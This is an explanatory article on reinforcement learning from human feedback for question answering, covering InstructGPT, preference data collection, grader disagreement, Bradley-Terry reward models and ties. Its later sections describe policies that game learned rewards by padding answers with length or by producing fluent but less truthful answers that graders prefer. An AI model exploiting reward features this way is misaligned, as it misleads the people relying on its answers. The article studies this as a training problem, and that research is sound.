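# Preference Training and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Question Answering

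## Why language models are trained on human preferences to answer questions

Preference training improves a language model using human judgements about which of several answers to the same question is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect these judgements, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT in 2022 and ChatGPT later that year, and Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and others have used it since. RLHF is part of post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's first and largest round, on text mostly from the web.

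Preference training relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. That assumption is safe enough for a question about the capital of Peru, but much less safe when the answer is a page long, depends on six linked steps, or concerns a drug the reader has never heard of.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Given a question, it produces text that would plausibly come next on a page, which may be an answer, a second question, a list of options or the rest of a forum thread.

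*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training from the Allen Institute for AI, gave only two sentences, saying that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

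Training a language model to predict text rewards it for matching what people tend to write, even when that is a popular misconception. It also treats a wrong year as one badly predicted word among many, no worse than an unexpected adjective, though the error may ruin the whole answer for the person asking.

### Learning from examples, and where that stops

One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a range of questions and developers continue the next-word training on those examples alone. The model learns the format quickly. Some researchers hold that a model learns nearly all its knowledge before this stage, so a small set of examples is enough to teach it how to present that knowledge. Lambert traces this view to a paper called *LIMA*. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model's manner a great deal, but he rejects the larger conclusion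 because the gains often fail to carry over to harder tasks, and because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise scores across a set of reasoning tests.

Imitation limits how good a model's answers can become. The model is trained to match the labeller's example word by word, so it gets no credit for a better answer, and a false answer that differs from the example by a single word counts as nearly correct. The model also never sees a bad answer marked as bad. Preference training differs on all three points because it evaluates whole responses and provides information about what to avoid as well as what to produce.

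People can also generally judge answers to ordinary questions more easily than they can write them. Writing a good page on why bond prices fall when interest rates rise takes knowledge and perhaps half an hour. Picking the clearer of two such pages takes a few minutes, and someone who could not have written either may still choose well. Judging loses this advantage when checking an answer takes the same expertise as producing it. Comparisons also capture tastes that nobody can put into a rule. Lambert explains that developers use preference data because they cannot write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer.

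### One question through the three stages

Suppose the question is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?"

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a labeller writes an example answer to a question such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The answer might explain that chlorophyll, the green pigment, breaks down as the days shorten, which reveals the yellow and orange pigments already in the leaf, and that some trees also make a red pigment. Developers train the base model on this answer and thousands of others. When asked about leaves, the model now explains why they change colour, whereas before it might have continued with more quiz questions.

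The second stage produces the reward model. The fine-tuned model generates, say, four answers to the question, and a labeller ranks them. A clear paragraph that covers the yellows and the reds comes first, followed by a single correct sentence about chlorophyll, then a longer, very fluent answer that wrongly gives frost as the cause, and finally an answer that drifts into gardening tips. This ranking contains six comparisons, because four answers make six pairs. Developers then train the reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned model altered to output a single number, to give the higher-ranked answer in each pair the higher score. After training on enough rankings, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

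The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, generates new answers to a large pool of questions, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm (OpenAI used one called PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times without human involvement. Training also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards odd answers that score well but read badly.

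If the labeller had believed the frost story and ranked it first, nothing later in the pipeline would have caught the mistake. The reward model would have learned to give such answers high scores, and reinforcement learning would have made them more common.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Preference training began outside language modelling. In an early system called TAMER, people scored an agent's actions as it worked, and the agent learned from a model of those scores. Christiano and colleagues (2017) simplified the task by asking people to compare segments of behaviour from simulated robots and Atari games. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward while people continued to make new comparisons. Lambert concludes from this work that, in some domains, having people choose between behaviours can be more effective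 than having them interact with the environment directly.

Ziegler and colleagues applied preference training to text in 2019, using it to continue passages in a given style and to summarise. Their paper established much of the vocabulary still in use, including "reward model" and "KL distance". Stiennon and colleagues studied summarisation more fully in 2020. Both projects trained models on narrow tasks, and InstructGPT was an attempt to extend the method to whatever people asked.

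*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, its base model at the time. The company used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors as labellers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and the labellers wrote the rest. About 13,000 prompts had written demonstrations, 33,000 had rankings of between four and nine answers, and 31,000 had no labels and were used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Questions were a minority of the prompts. The labellers classified about 12% as open questions and under 3% as questions about a supplied text, compared with 46% that asked the model to generate something.

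Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They ranked models trained only with supervised fine-tuning between the two. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

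Those win rates should be read cautiously because they measure what the training optimised, the preferences of people working under OpenAI's instructions. The team partly addressed this concern by hiring labellers who had contributed no training data, who also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But these labellers came from the same vendors and, like the original ones, judged prompts written by other people without knowing what the writers needed the answers for.

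The evidence on truthfulness is more mixed. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues report in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, but their results section describes the improvement as small but significant. The second description is safer to rely on. The 1.3B InstructGPT was an exception, doing slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. Labellers preferred this same model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, so already in 2022 a model's answers could be more appealing without being more truthful.

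After reinforcement learning, the models scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test answering questions about a passage; on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the sensible continuation of a text; and on French-to-English translation. OpenAI calls such losses an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the original next-word training back in reduced the losses on all of these tests and raised the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still scored lower on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well.

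InstructGPT still made mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated several theories, some of them credited to unnamed experts. The team attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model's answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result, along with a list of the factors involved. The team suspected that this hedging came partly from its instructions to labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

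### Kinds of question and what makes them hard to grade

Short factual questions, such as who was president in 2006, are relatively easy to grade because the grader can look up the answer. The grader still has to accept different wordings and notice when the facts have changed. The grader also can't tell from a correct answer whether the model guessed, and a correct guess will usually score higher than "I don't know".

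Long-form questions need an explanation of several sentences or more. A decent account of how the 2008 financial crisis began might make thirty claims, but a grader comparing two accounts gives a single overall verdict. Each account may get some claims right that the other gets wrong. A grader in a hurry can easily judge by tone, order and length instead.

The final answer to a multi-step question may be easy to check even when the reasoning behind it is hard to check. For example, to work out which of the two countries on the island of Hispaniola had more people in 1950, a model has to identify the countries, find their populations and compare them, but a model that guesses one of the two at random will still be right half the time. Reasoning that is sound except for one early mistake can also lead to a wrong answer, and a grader who looks only at the final answer will treat it the same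 as nonsense.

Other questions are beyond the grader's expertise. OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip these, which is sensible but leaves few comparisons in the areas where a reader most needs the model to be right. Skipping also doesn't help when graders don't notice that they lack the expertise. When asked what a list was for in a short computer program, GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a fluent explanation that OpenAI noted "isn't quite correct". A grader who couldn't read the code would have had good reason to prefer InstructGPT's answer and couldn't have seen the error.

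A complex question here is one that needs a long explanation, several linked steps, or knowledge that most graders lack, and many real questions need all three. Contested questions, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, are a separate problem. They have no answer to look up, and two careful graders may disagree because they value different things. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time across all prompts. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data seldom recorded disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that a model should always be trained to match the average labeller's preferences in such cases, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

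### Preference training in 2026

Comparisons of answers are now one training signal among several. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes in which a laboratory trains many specialist models and merges them into one. Much of that training uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking an answer against a known result, or rubrics, which are written criteria that another model applies. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off: reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) report makes verifiable rewards the main stage of reinforcement learning, followed by RLHF to improve how the model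 follows instructions and deals with users. DeepSeek moved further from InstructGPT's design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it dropped the conventional reward model, and for tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations. People are still part of the process at Anthropic, whose *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers.

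## Collecting comparisons of answers

Comparisons of answers are expensive to collect, and developers publish little about how they collect them. In *Preference Data*, Lambert writes that he knows of no open model whose developer has released both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### One labelling task

A question such as "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" may come from a customer's chat, a contractor paid to write questions, or a public forum.

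The developer then samples two answers, preferably from the model in training or a closely related one. Lambert calls such data "on-policy". Model families differ in writing style, so a reward model trained only on one family's answers is less reliable at scoring another's. The drawback is that the two answers are often very similar. In this example, answer A explains in three sentences that the starch in bread slowly re-forms crystals, and that this happens fastest a little above freezing. Answer B is longer and better laid out, but it wrongly gives the fridge's dry air as the cause.

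The grader sees the question and both answers side by side, with a scale below and perhaps a box for comments. The grader also has instructions, often a long document of priorities and difficult cases, which can determine which answer they choose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about someone, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. In *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark of long-form answers, graders compared both answers with a reference text and chose the more informative and complete one. Many people would rather receive answer B about the bread, but a grader with a reference text on starch would choose A.

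Rating scales differ mainly in whether they allow a tie. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through "about the same" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to choose. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won. The winning answer may still be bad, since the label records only that it was preferred to the alternative.

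How ties are handled can greatly change a dataset's apparent quality. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, so the "majority" expert verdict often depends on the tie-breaking rule. The experts and the crowd named opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs under one rule and 29.8% under another.

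Most developers buy this work from vendors. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers can expect to throw away more of the early batches than of later ones, because both sides are still agreeing on what the instructions mean.

### What each source of judgements measures

Paid graders follow the buyer's instructions and have no personal use for the answers. Their labels record how well an answer seems to meet the buyer's standard, as judged by an outsider in limited time.

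In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) compared experts' reasons for preferring an answer with those of ordinary paid graders (crowdworkers). They hired experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare 140 pairs of answers. They read 50 of the experts' justifications and 50 from crowdworkers who had compared answers for WebGPT, OpenAI's early web-searching model. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts named completeness as decisive 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers more often chose an answer for being concise or specific, which a grader can see without knowing the subject. Both groups cited ease of understanding most often as the deciding factor. The two groups judged different questions, and the crowdworkers wrote much shorter justifications,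 which may explain part of the gap.

Expert labels come closer to measuring whether an answer is right, but they are slow to collect, at 15 to 30 minutes per question, and still reflect a good deal of personal taste. The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts weighing accuracy, completeness and clarity differently, rather than to mistakes. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts' choices 68% of the time, while one expert matched another about 80% of the time.

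Chatbot users judge answers to their own questions by choosing between two answers or clicking thumbs up or down. Unlike hired graders, they know what they wanted, but they often don't know the correct answer. Their clicks measure how satisfied they are as they read, and the interface affects that satisfaction. Lambert notes that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

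Forum votes are the cheapest source of comparisons, but they least resemble side-by-side judgements. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) used votes to find good answers to imitate. It kept only threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" where the question and at least one answer had a score of two or more. This left 272,000 questions, each with its top-scoring answer as the reference. For 63% of these questions, at least one other answer also met the threshold.

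Turning such scores into comparisons is harder because an answer posted early has more time to collect votes. Researchers at Stanford tried to correct for this in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. They inferred a preference only where the later comment had the higher score, since it had overcome a disadvantage in visibility. The correction is only partial because scores are public and a high score attracts further votes. Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, has a similar problem. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that voters there see the answers in order of votes, with the asker's accepted answer marked. The Stanford researchers also warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

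Xu and colleagues had experts compare highly upvoted answers with less upvoted ones, which gives a rough check on how well votes reflect answer quality. The experts preferred the more upvoted answer 62.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was 80% in history and 40% in technology, but each field had ten or fewer such pairs.

### LFQA-HP-1M and the features of preferred answers

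The largest public collection of comparisons for long-form questions consists mostly of forum votes. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons covering 300,000 questions. Most come from SHP-2, a larger successor to SHP that adds Stack Exchange. The collection also includes 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models, along with 3,300 expert judgements, and about 17,000 comparisons from a set that Xu and colleagues compiled.

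Many of the prompts were not long-form questions, so the team wrote a definition and had a language model apply it. A question qualifies if it expresses one clear need for information and takes several sentences of explanation to answer. The definition excludes requests for personal advice and questions that combine several loosely related parts. In a test on 100 questions, human graders judged about 92% of those the chosen model accepted to be long-form, but the model missed about 41% of the long-form questions. The dataset therefore contains relatively few questions that aren't long-form, but it lacks many of the complicated, multi-part questions people ask chatbots.

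Jahan and colleagues call all 1.3 million items human preference annotations, but at most about 53,000 come from the Arena and Xu sources. For the rest, more than nine in ten, the preference is inferred from vote totals and posting times, and no one may ever have compared the two answers directly.

To find out what the preferred answers had in common, the team took a sample of about 5,000 comparisons and scored each answer on nine features with automatic tools. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that answer A wins from the differences between the two answers' scores:

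P(A preferred) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₉d₉)

Here each d is A's score minus B's on one feature, each w is that feature's fitted weight, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
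| Relevance | −0.31 |

A one-unit lead in coherence raises an answer's odds of winning by about 80%, and a one-unit lead in factuality raises them by about 5%. Factuality's weight is less than a tenth of coherence's, so Jahan and colleagues overstate its influence when they describe it as moderate.

The small weight on factuality doesn't show that people don't care about truth. A language model scored coherence and completeness directly, while factuality came from an automatic claim checker, and noise in a measurement shrinks its estimated weight in a regression. Overlap between features also distorts the weights, which may be why relevance has a negative one. The result still fits Xu and colleagues' finding about crowdworkers, because voters reward the qualities they can see and most of them can't tell whether a claim is false.

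This simple formula predicted the human choice in 68% of held-out comparisons. As AI judges, GPT-4o predicted it in 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each did so in 68%. All three models are old by now, but the labels themselves may prevent any method from scoring much higher.

The team also tested the AI judges for bias. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered accuracy by about 2 points for Gemini and Llama and raised it by half a point for GPT-4o. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when a judge changes its verdict on many pairs, because the judge can gain as many correct verdicts as it loses. Jha counted the changed verdicts directly, with three newer open models judging MultiPref. Swapping the order reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs.

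Jahan and colleagues checked how often a judge had picked the longer answer when it disagreed with the human label. GPT-4o had done so in 248 of its 419 disagreements and Gemini in 248 of 432. Llama was closer to even, at 232 of 431. The judges were also sometimes inconsistent, preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. This happened in 4.7% of the testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama and 15.3% for Gemini.

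### Five experts and 200 research questions

If lack of knowledge and hasty reading were the only problems, experts with plenty of time should largely agree. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI tested something close to this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real computer science questions that systems answer with long, cited reports. Five experts, four of them with doctorates, ranked three reports on each of 200 questions with gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. The rankings gave 600 comparisons, three per question, and two experts judged each one.

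The experts agreed on 55.0% of the comparisons. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), chance agreement would be a third or somewhat more. Hwang and colleagues counted a tie against a win as a disagreement, and they report that giving half credit for these cases raises agreement to 82.9%. Half credit could add at most 22.5 points, so either the paper's description or its calculation must be wrong. If the 82.9% is even roughly right, though, most disagreements were between a win and a tie, and experts seldom chose opposite winners.

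Agreement also depended on how different the reports were. It was 73.1% for comparisons between a strong system and a weak one, but only 55.3% for comparisons between the two best systems. This is a problem for preference training, where on-policy pairs are preferred, because comparing two answers from the same model is more like comparing the two best systems than comparing a strong one with a weak one.

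The benchmark's AI judge scores each report on how much of the necessary content it covers, how much of it is relevant, whether claims have supporting citations, and whether the citations support the claims. The judge's overall score picked the same winner as the experts 51.6% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. When scores were averaged over many questions, the judge's ranking of the six systems was moderately similar to the experts' (a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 is identical order). The correlation fell to 0.25 for individual reports. A large set of overall preferences can therefore help identify the better system even if it is a poor guide to the quality of any one answer.

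In a further round, experts ranked the reports and also judged each quality separately. This took 90 minutes for three reports. They flagged irrelevant paragraphs, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. Some experts chose questions near their own field. In another version, all five experts wrote their own questions on topics they knew very well.

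| AI judge's score | Human judgement | Near own field | Own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Overall ranking | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| Coverage | Coverage rating | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | Overall ranking | 31.7% | 22.7% |
| Relevance | Relevance rating | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Overall | Overall ranking | 65.0% | 57.3% |

Asking directly about coverage more than doubled the agreement on it. The scores for whether citations support their claims hardly changed, partly because the experts and the judge had picked different claims to check. When 15 other researchers checked the same claims as the judge, they agreed with it 75% of the time.

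These figures compare a person's judgments with an AI judge's. Only one expert judged each question in this round, so the study does not show whether two experts would agree more about coverage than about overall quality.

People with deeper expertise didn't agree with the judge more often overall. Hwang and colleagues conclude that AI judges resemble a general researcher more than a specialist, but the difference in agreement (65.0% of 60 comparisons against 57.3% of 75) could easily be due to chance. Better evidence comes from a follow-up in which experts reviewed 151 disagreements with the judge about relevance and kept their own verdict only 15 to 17% of the time. Experts working near their field more often switched to the judge's view, while those who had written the question more often called the difference subjective.

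The experts' rankings also reflected different priorities. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of coverage and relevance, while another expert gave far more weight to citations. Training on both sets of labels as a single measure of quality would mix these priorities.

### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels don't express any preference. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People with no opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

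Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels by what produced them. A non-attitude is a response from someone with no view. A constructed preference is one the grader forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording. A measurement artefact comes from a confusing task or a careless reading. The remaining labels reflect genuine preferences, which should stay the same when the question is repeated. Graders may also understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as comforting, and repeating the question won't reveal this because each grader answers consistently.

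Their evidence comes from people who rated near-identical material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The team examined 44 inconsistent cases where the question and answer were identical and classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the 57% doesn't estimate the share of non-attitudes among all labels.

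Comparisons may be more consistent than ratings, since people see both answers at once. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked ten participants to repeat their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that weak preferences are unstable even in comparisons. Developers who record only the winning answer can't tell these preferences from strong ones.

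The usual reply is that graders' errors average out. Suppose each grader has a 60% chance of picking the better answer, independently of the others. A majority of nine graders will be right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Developers seldom buy 101 labels for one pair, but training a reward model has a similar effect because it fits one scoring rule to thousands of related pairs.

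There is good evidence that noisy comparisons can still be useful. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, labelled only by which had more net votes. With more data, the models kept getting better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the point. The larger models also got better at telling correct from incorrect answers on several tests in areas such as mathematics and coding, so the votes clearly carry information about correctness. Jha studied MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet both groups' labels put the six models in the same order. Jha warns against relying on this for longer lists, and estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change place in a list of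 ten.

Averaging reduces only the errors that graders make independently. We can write a grader's impression of an answer as q + b + e, where q is the answer's real quality, b is a bias that all the graders share, and e is that grader's random error. As we add graders, the average of e shrinks towards zero, but b does not change. If 60% of people wrongly believe that dry air makes bread stale in the fridge, a single grader will choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, and a majority of 101 graders will choose it 98% of the time.

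Shared errors are common in this kind of data. Forum voters see one another's scores, and paid graders tend to reward the same visible qualities. Lambert lists other shared biases, including a liking for long answers, for answers that agree with the user, and for whatever comes at the start. Ghafouri and colleagues add that inconsistent raters can err in the same direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain some of this, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Opinions are also less settled on harm than on whether an explanation of bread is clear. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels are probably sound where one answer is plainly better, and that nobody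 has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent graders produces a better reward model.

Averaging ratings is also the wrong solution when graders split into groups with different opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings of the same answer often form clusters instead of scattering around a middle value. If half the graders love an answer and half dislike it, the average doesn't reflect either group's opinion.

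Graders who share a factual error need more information to catch it. Wang and colleagues found that 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, where many voters know the subject, trained a better model than the same number from Reddit or Quora. The graders for *LFQA-E* had a background in the relevant subjects and had to reach 90% consistency on a trial set before starting. They picked out the key points in the reference answer and looked for them in each answer. A grader doing this would notice that answer B never mentions starch, but someone first has to find or write a sound reference for every question.

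## Learning a reward model from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer the policy generates. The reward model learns to assign these scores from comparisons that record only which of two answers is better.

### A language model with one output

As a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token (a word or part of a word). Its output layer normally turns that list into a probability for every token that could come next. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, removed this layer from a fine-tuned GPT-3 and trained the rest to take in a question and an answer with its references, and to output a single number. In the standard version that Lambert describes, a small new layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

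r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, h is the hidden state at the last token and w is the list of weights. Developers use the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state reflects the whole answer.

Jahan and colleagues fitted a regression of much the same form to forum votes, but with nine features they had picked by hand. A reward model has thousands of features, and training changes them as well as their weights. The model can therefore respond to what an answer claims, but nobody can find out what it rewards by reading its weights.

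### The Bradley-Terry model

The scores get their meaning from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is the sigmoid, σ, of the difference in their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

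Training adjusts the network so that the choices graders actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and developers minimise its average over the dataset.

Suppose the reward model scores the two answers about why bread goes stale in the fridge, giving 1.2 to the short, correct one about starch and 0.2 to the longer one that blames dry air. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the grader will prefer the starch answer. If the grader chooses it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the grader chooses the dry-air answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31.

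The second label also changes the scores more, because the slope of the loss is 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the first. A label that contradicts the prediction therefore has almost three times the effect, whether or not the grader was right. If 73 of every 100 graders choose the starch answer, the opposing changes cancel out when the score difference is 1.

### Why only differences matter

Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies on the scale, and because graders compare answers to the same question, the zero point can differ between questions. If an answer about bread scores 3 and an answer about bond prices scores 1, the first isn't necessarily better. Two bad answers can also both score highly.

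*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, which an ordinary classifier can also learn to do. Correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies.

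### Ties

The basic formula doesn't cover ties, where a grader thinks two answers are equally good. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each answer, which makes the loss the average of the two losses above. This average is 0.81 when the scores differ by 1 and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when they are equal, so training on ties pulls the two scores together.

Another approach gives ties a probability of their own. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension from 1967 in which

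P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B − log θ)

and θ, which is at least 1, sets how readily graders call a tie. With θ = 2 and a true difference of 1, A wins 57.6% of comparisons, B wins 15.5%, and the other 26.9% are ties. If the rating scale doesn't allow ties and undecided graders choose at random, A's share rises to 71.0%, and the basic formula then gives a difference of 0.90 instead of 1.

Liu and colleagues prove that ignoring ties always shrinks differences if graders behave like this, but they had no dataset of human-labelled ties to test their approach on. The proof also assumes that undecided graders choose at random. If they tend to pick the longer answer instead, their labels will favour length.

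### What the formula assumes about graders

Giving each answer one number assumes that quality lies on a single scale. An answer that is more accurate than another but harder to follow must still score higher, lower or the same.

It also assumes that choices are consistent. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A scores 2 points higher than C, and graders should prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent graders who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

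Finally, the formula doesn't depend on who is judging. If graders compare only two answers, and half firmly prefer one while half firmly prefer the other, the reward model gives both the same score, as it would if every grader were indifferent.

Suppose the question is "How does a vaccine work?" and half the graders are beginners while the other half are biology students. There are four answers: a plain one in everyday words, a technical one about antigens and B cells, a middling one, and a vague version of the middling one. Each group ranks the other's favourite last. If graders compare every pair equally often, the formula gives these scores:

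| Answer | Beginners' rank | Students' rank | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 4 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Technical | 4 | 1 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Middling | 2 | 2 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Vague | 3 | 3 | 33% | −0.53 |

The middling answer gets the highest score although no grader likes it best, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to give it to everyone. The scores also imply that 74% of graders prefer the middling answer to the vague one, when all of them do, and that 63% prefer it to the plain one, when only half do.

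Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens in general. With unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting scores, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this rule favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. They add that many developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair before training, which hides how evenly graders were split.

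The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the pool. In the vaccine example, adding more copies of the vague answer would raise the middling answer's share of wins without anyone changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

Averaging graders' preferences does little harm on a short factual question, where graders who know the answer mostly want the same thing. It does more harm on explanations, where the right level of detail depends on the reader. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some graders had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted, so a developer could at least see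 the disagreement.

### Length

A reward model uses whatever features of an answer help predict the labels. Some are superficial, and the most studied of these is length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 answers against their length and found a strong correlation. Length is a reasonable clue to quality, since a longer answer often covers more, but it becomes a problem when a policy learns to add words without adding content.

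In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward from reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. They used three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long-form answers from WebGPT, Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes, and RLCD, a set of dialogues with artificially generated preferences. For each set they trained a reward model and then a policy, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They sorted the answers from before and after reinforcement learning into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band, where any gain can't come from a large change in length.

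They then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of AI judges compared both kinds of policy with the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
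| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
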